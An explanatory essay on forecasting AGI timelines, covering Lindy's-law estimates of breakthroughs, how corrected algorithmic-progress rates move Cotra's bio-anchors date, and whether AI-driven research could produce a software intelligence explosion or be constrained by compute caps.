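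The law has versions that contradict each other. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that the median and the average remaining life can't both equal the present age. Alexander's percentages assume that the median does. If the average does instead, the chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years is 1 − (9/12)², or 44 percent.

Ord also explains why the law can hold for something that isn't getting more durable. Suppose a breakthrough has the same chance of arriving every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year without one is evidence that the chance is low, so the expected wait grows. The pattern disappears if the chance rises exponentially, which could happen if research effort keeps growing fast enough and the remaining ideas don't get harder to find. Alexander expects growth in the field to bring the next advance sooner than the law predicts, and treats the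 law's figures as an upper limit on the wait.

Caves makes the more basic objection. Gott's formula is true of a process picked at random when nobody knows its age. Once the age is known, the prediction depends on what one already believed about how long such things last. The formula is reasonable only if the process has no identifiable time scale. In 1996 Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, and got about a 10 percent chance that they would win by 2005. Assuming that every major-league team was equally likely to win each year gave 26 percent, and the White Sox won in 2005.

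In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, Alexander defends Lindy's law as the default under "true ignorance". AI researchers are not that ignorant, because they know that RLVR needs a model that sometimes succeeds and that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The growth of compute therefore gives them some idea of when such techniques become worth using. Forethought gives the example that if nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would be obviously better than an LSTM in 2026, perhaps 100 times as efficient instead of 1,000. Larger budgets make such an idea harder to miss, so at least some breakthroughs are less random than a list of dates suggests.

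*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that similar rules usually overestimate the chance of something that has never happened, and gives AGI as an example. Alexander partly avoids this problem by counting advances that have precedents. However, an advance as large as the transformer need not be the one that AGI requires. A breakthrough in video generation in 2028, for example, might not supply what LeCun thinks is missing. The 25 percent is therefore closer to an upper limit on the chance of the necessary breakthrough, unless any advance of that size would be enough.

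Alexander's argument is stronger on what follows a discovery. Because the data centers now exist, a laboratory could quickly train a large version of a new method, without the years of scaling up that followed the transformer. This assumes that the method suits existing chips and software, as the transformer did. He also expects laboratories to try neglected ideas as soon as scaling stops producing gains. The need for a breakthrough is therefore a poor reason to assume that AGI is decades away, though his argument doesn't show that it is near.

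### How one growth rate moved a forecast

Alexander recommends extrapolating from current scaling. The best-known forecast of that kind is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AGI using several biological comparisons, including the computing done by a human brain and the computing done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow, based on spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Her median date for AGI was in the early 2050s.

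*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress, about 1.3-fold a year, because classifying images is a narrow task with a clear benchmark, and researchers could not yet directly measure progress toward AGI. The research group Epoch AI later put the rate for language models at about threefold a year.

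Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year by Epoch AI's figures, while Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold. A simplified calculation gives a sense of what this does to a date. Suppose AGI needed a trillion times as much effective compute as developers had in 2020:

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years until a trillionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x, with Cotra's other assumptions | 3.6x | 22 |
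| 3x, with Cotra's other assumptions | 8.3x | 13 |
| 3x, with compute growth also corrected | 10.7x | 12 |
| 1.57x, with compute growth corrected | 5.7x | 16 |
| 10x, with compute growth corrected | 36x | 8 |

Changing the algorithmic rate alone brings the date forward by nine years, and correcting everything else adds only one more. The real models are more complicated, but their dates move in the same direction. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, and its median date was 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

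Cotra underestimated how fast methods improve, so her forecast came out too late. The corrected date is also uncertain. The last two rows, which use the joint gain from Patel and Han's experiment and Anson Ho's best guess, give dates eight years apart. Whitfill's objection to the threefold estimate could also make the date later. The 2030 date matches what many forecasters now believe, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the arrival of AGI would be. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* adds that the hard part is estimating how much compute AGI requires, and better estimates of growth rates don't help with that.

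Whichever rate is right, a forecast that treats it as a single number can be overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organization Apollo Research, criticized the model for treating such rates this way when they were highly uncertain. Partly for that reason, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

### If AI does the research

What drove past progress matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms. Those algorithms yield more or better AI researchers, which find still better algorithms. This happens too fast for anyone to build many new chips, so compute barely grows.

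Forecasters describe this feedback with a number, r, which is 1 if doubling all the research ever done also doubles the efficiency of AI software. If r is above 1, each improvement produces more than enough research effort for the next, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the feedback weakens. In the Epoch AI newsletter essay that supplied the tenfold guess, Ho reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

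Ho gives reasons to raise these estimates and reasons to lower them. They are based on software improving threefold a year, and if the true rate is closer to tenfold, research has been more productive than they imply. But they also include gains that came from training larger models rather than from research. Forethought reports that, according to Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient from 2017 to 2025 if compute grows as it actually did, but only 155 times as efficient if compute is held at 10¹⁸ operations. With compute held constant, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of that gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

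Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) guesses that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with training compute held constant. That would halve r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research doubles. If r had looked like 1.4, it would fall to 0.7. Doubling the research would then make software 1.6 times as efficient instead of 2.6 times, and the intelligence explosion would die out. The article concedes that this slowdown could very plausibly block an explosion.

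AI researchers might find techniques that work very well at existing budgets, or many small improvements that don't depend on scale. Ho thinks this is probably hard, since otherwise people would have found more of them already. Testing is also an obstacle, because many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Conversely, RLHF and reasoning training would probably have seemed a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

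Better data may be a way around the compute limit. If much of what people call algorithmic progress was progress in data, AI systems could perhaps keep improving by building better exercises for one another. But past improvements in data mostly brought training text closer to the level of human experts, by filtering out bad pages or paying specialists to write good ones. Beyond that level, AI systems would have to create better examples from scratch. They can now learn about the transformer from millions of pages written by people, but they would have no such pages about the method that replaces it. The data article predicts that these problems will slow an explosion, probably by less than a factor of two, but won't stop it from accelerating.

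Scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms useful, the number found so far is a poor guide to how many remain. An explosion that began with training runs of 10³² operations might yield many algorithms that are useless at today's scale. Forethought's newsletter leaves the question open. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than he did before, and puts the chance of software becoming 100,000 times as efficient in one year at about 15 percent.

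The same evidence bears on proposals to slow AI down. One draft treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and also restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If much of that fall came from larger training runs, the cap would stay effective for longer than its drafters expected, and there would be less need to restrict research. The AI 2040 plan would instead let training runs grow to 10³² operations by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs make the best algorithms easier to find.
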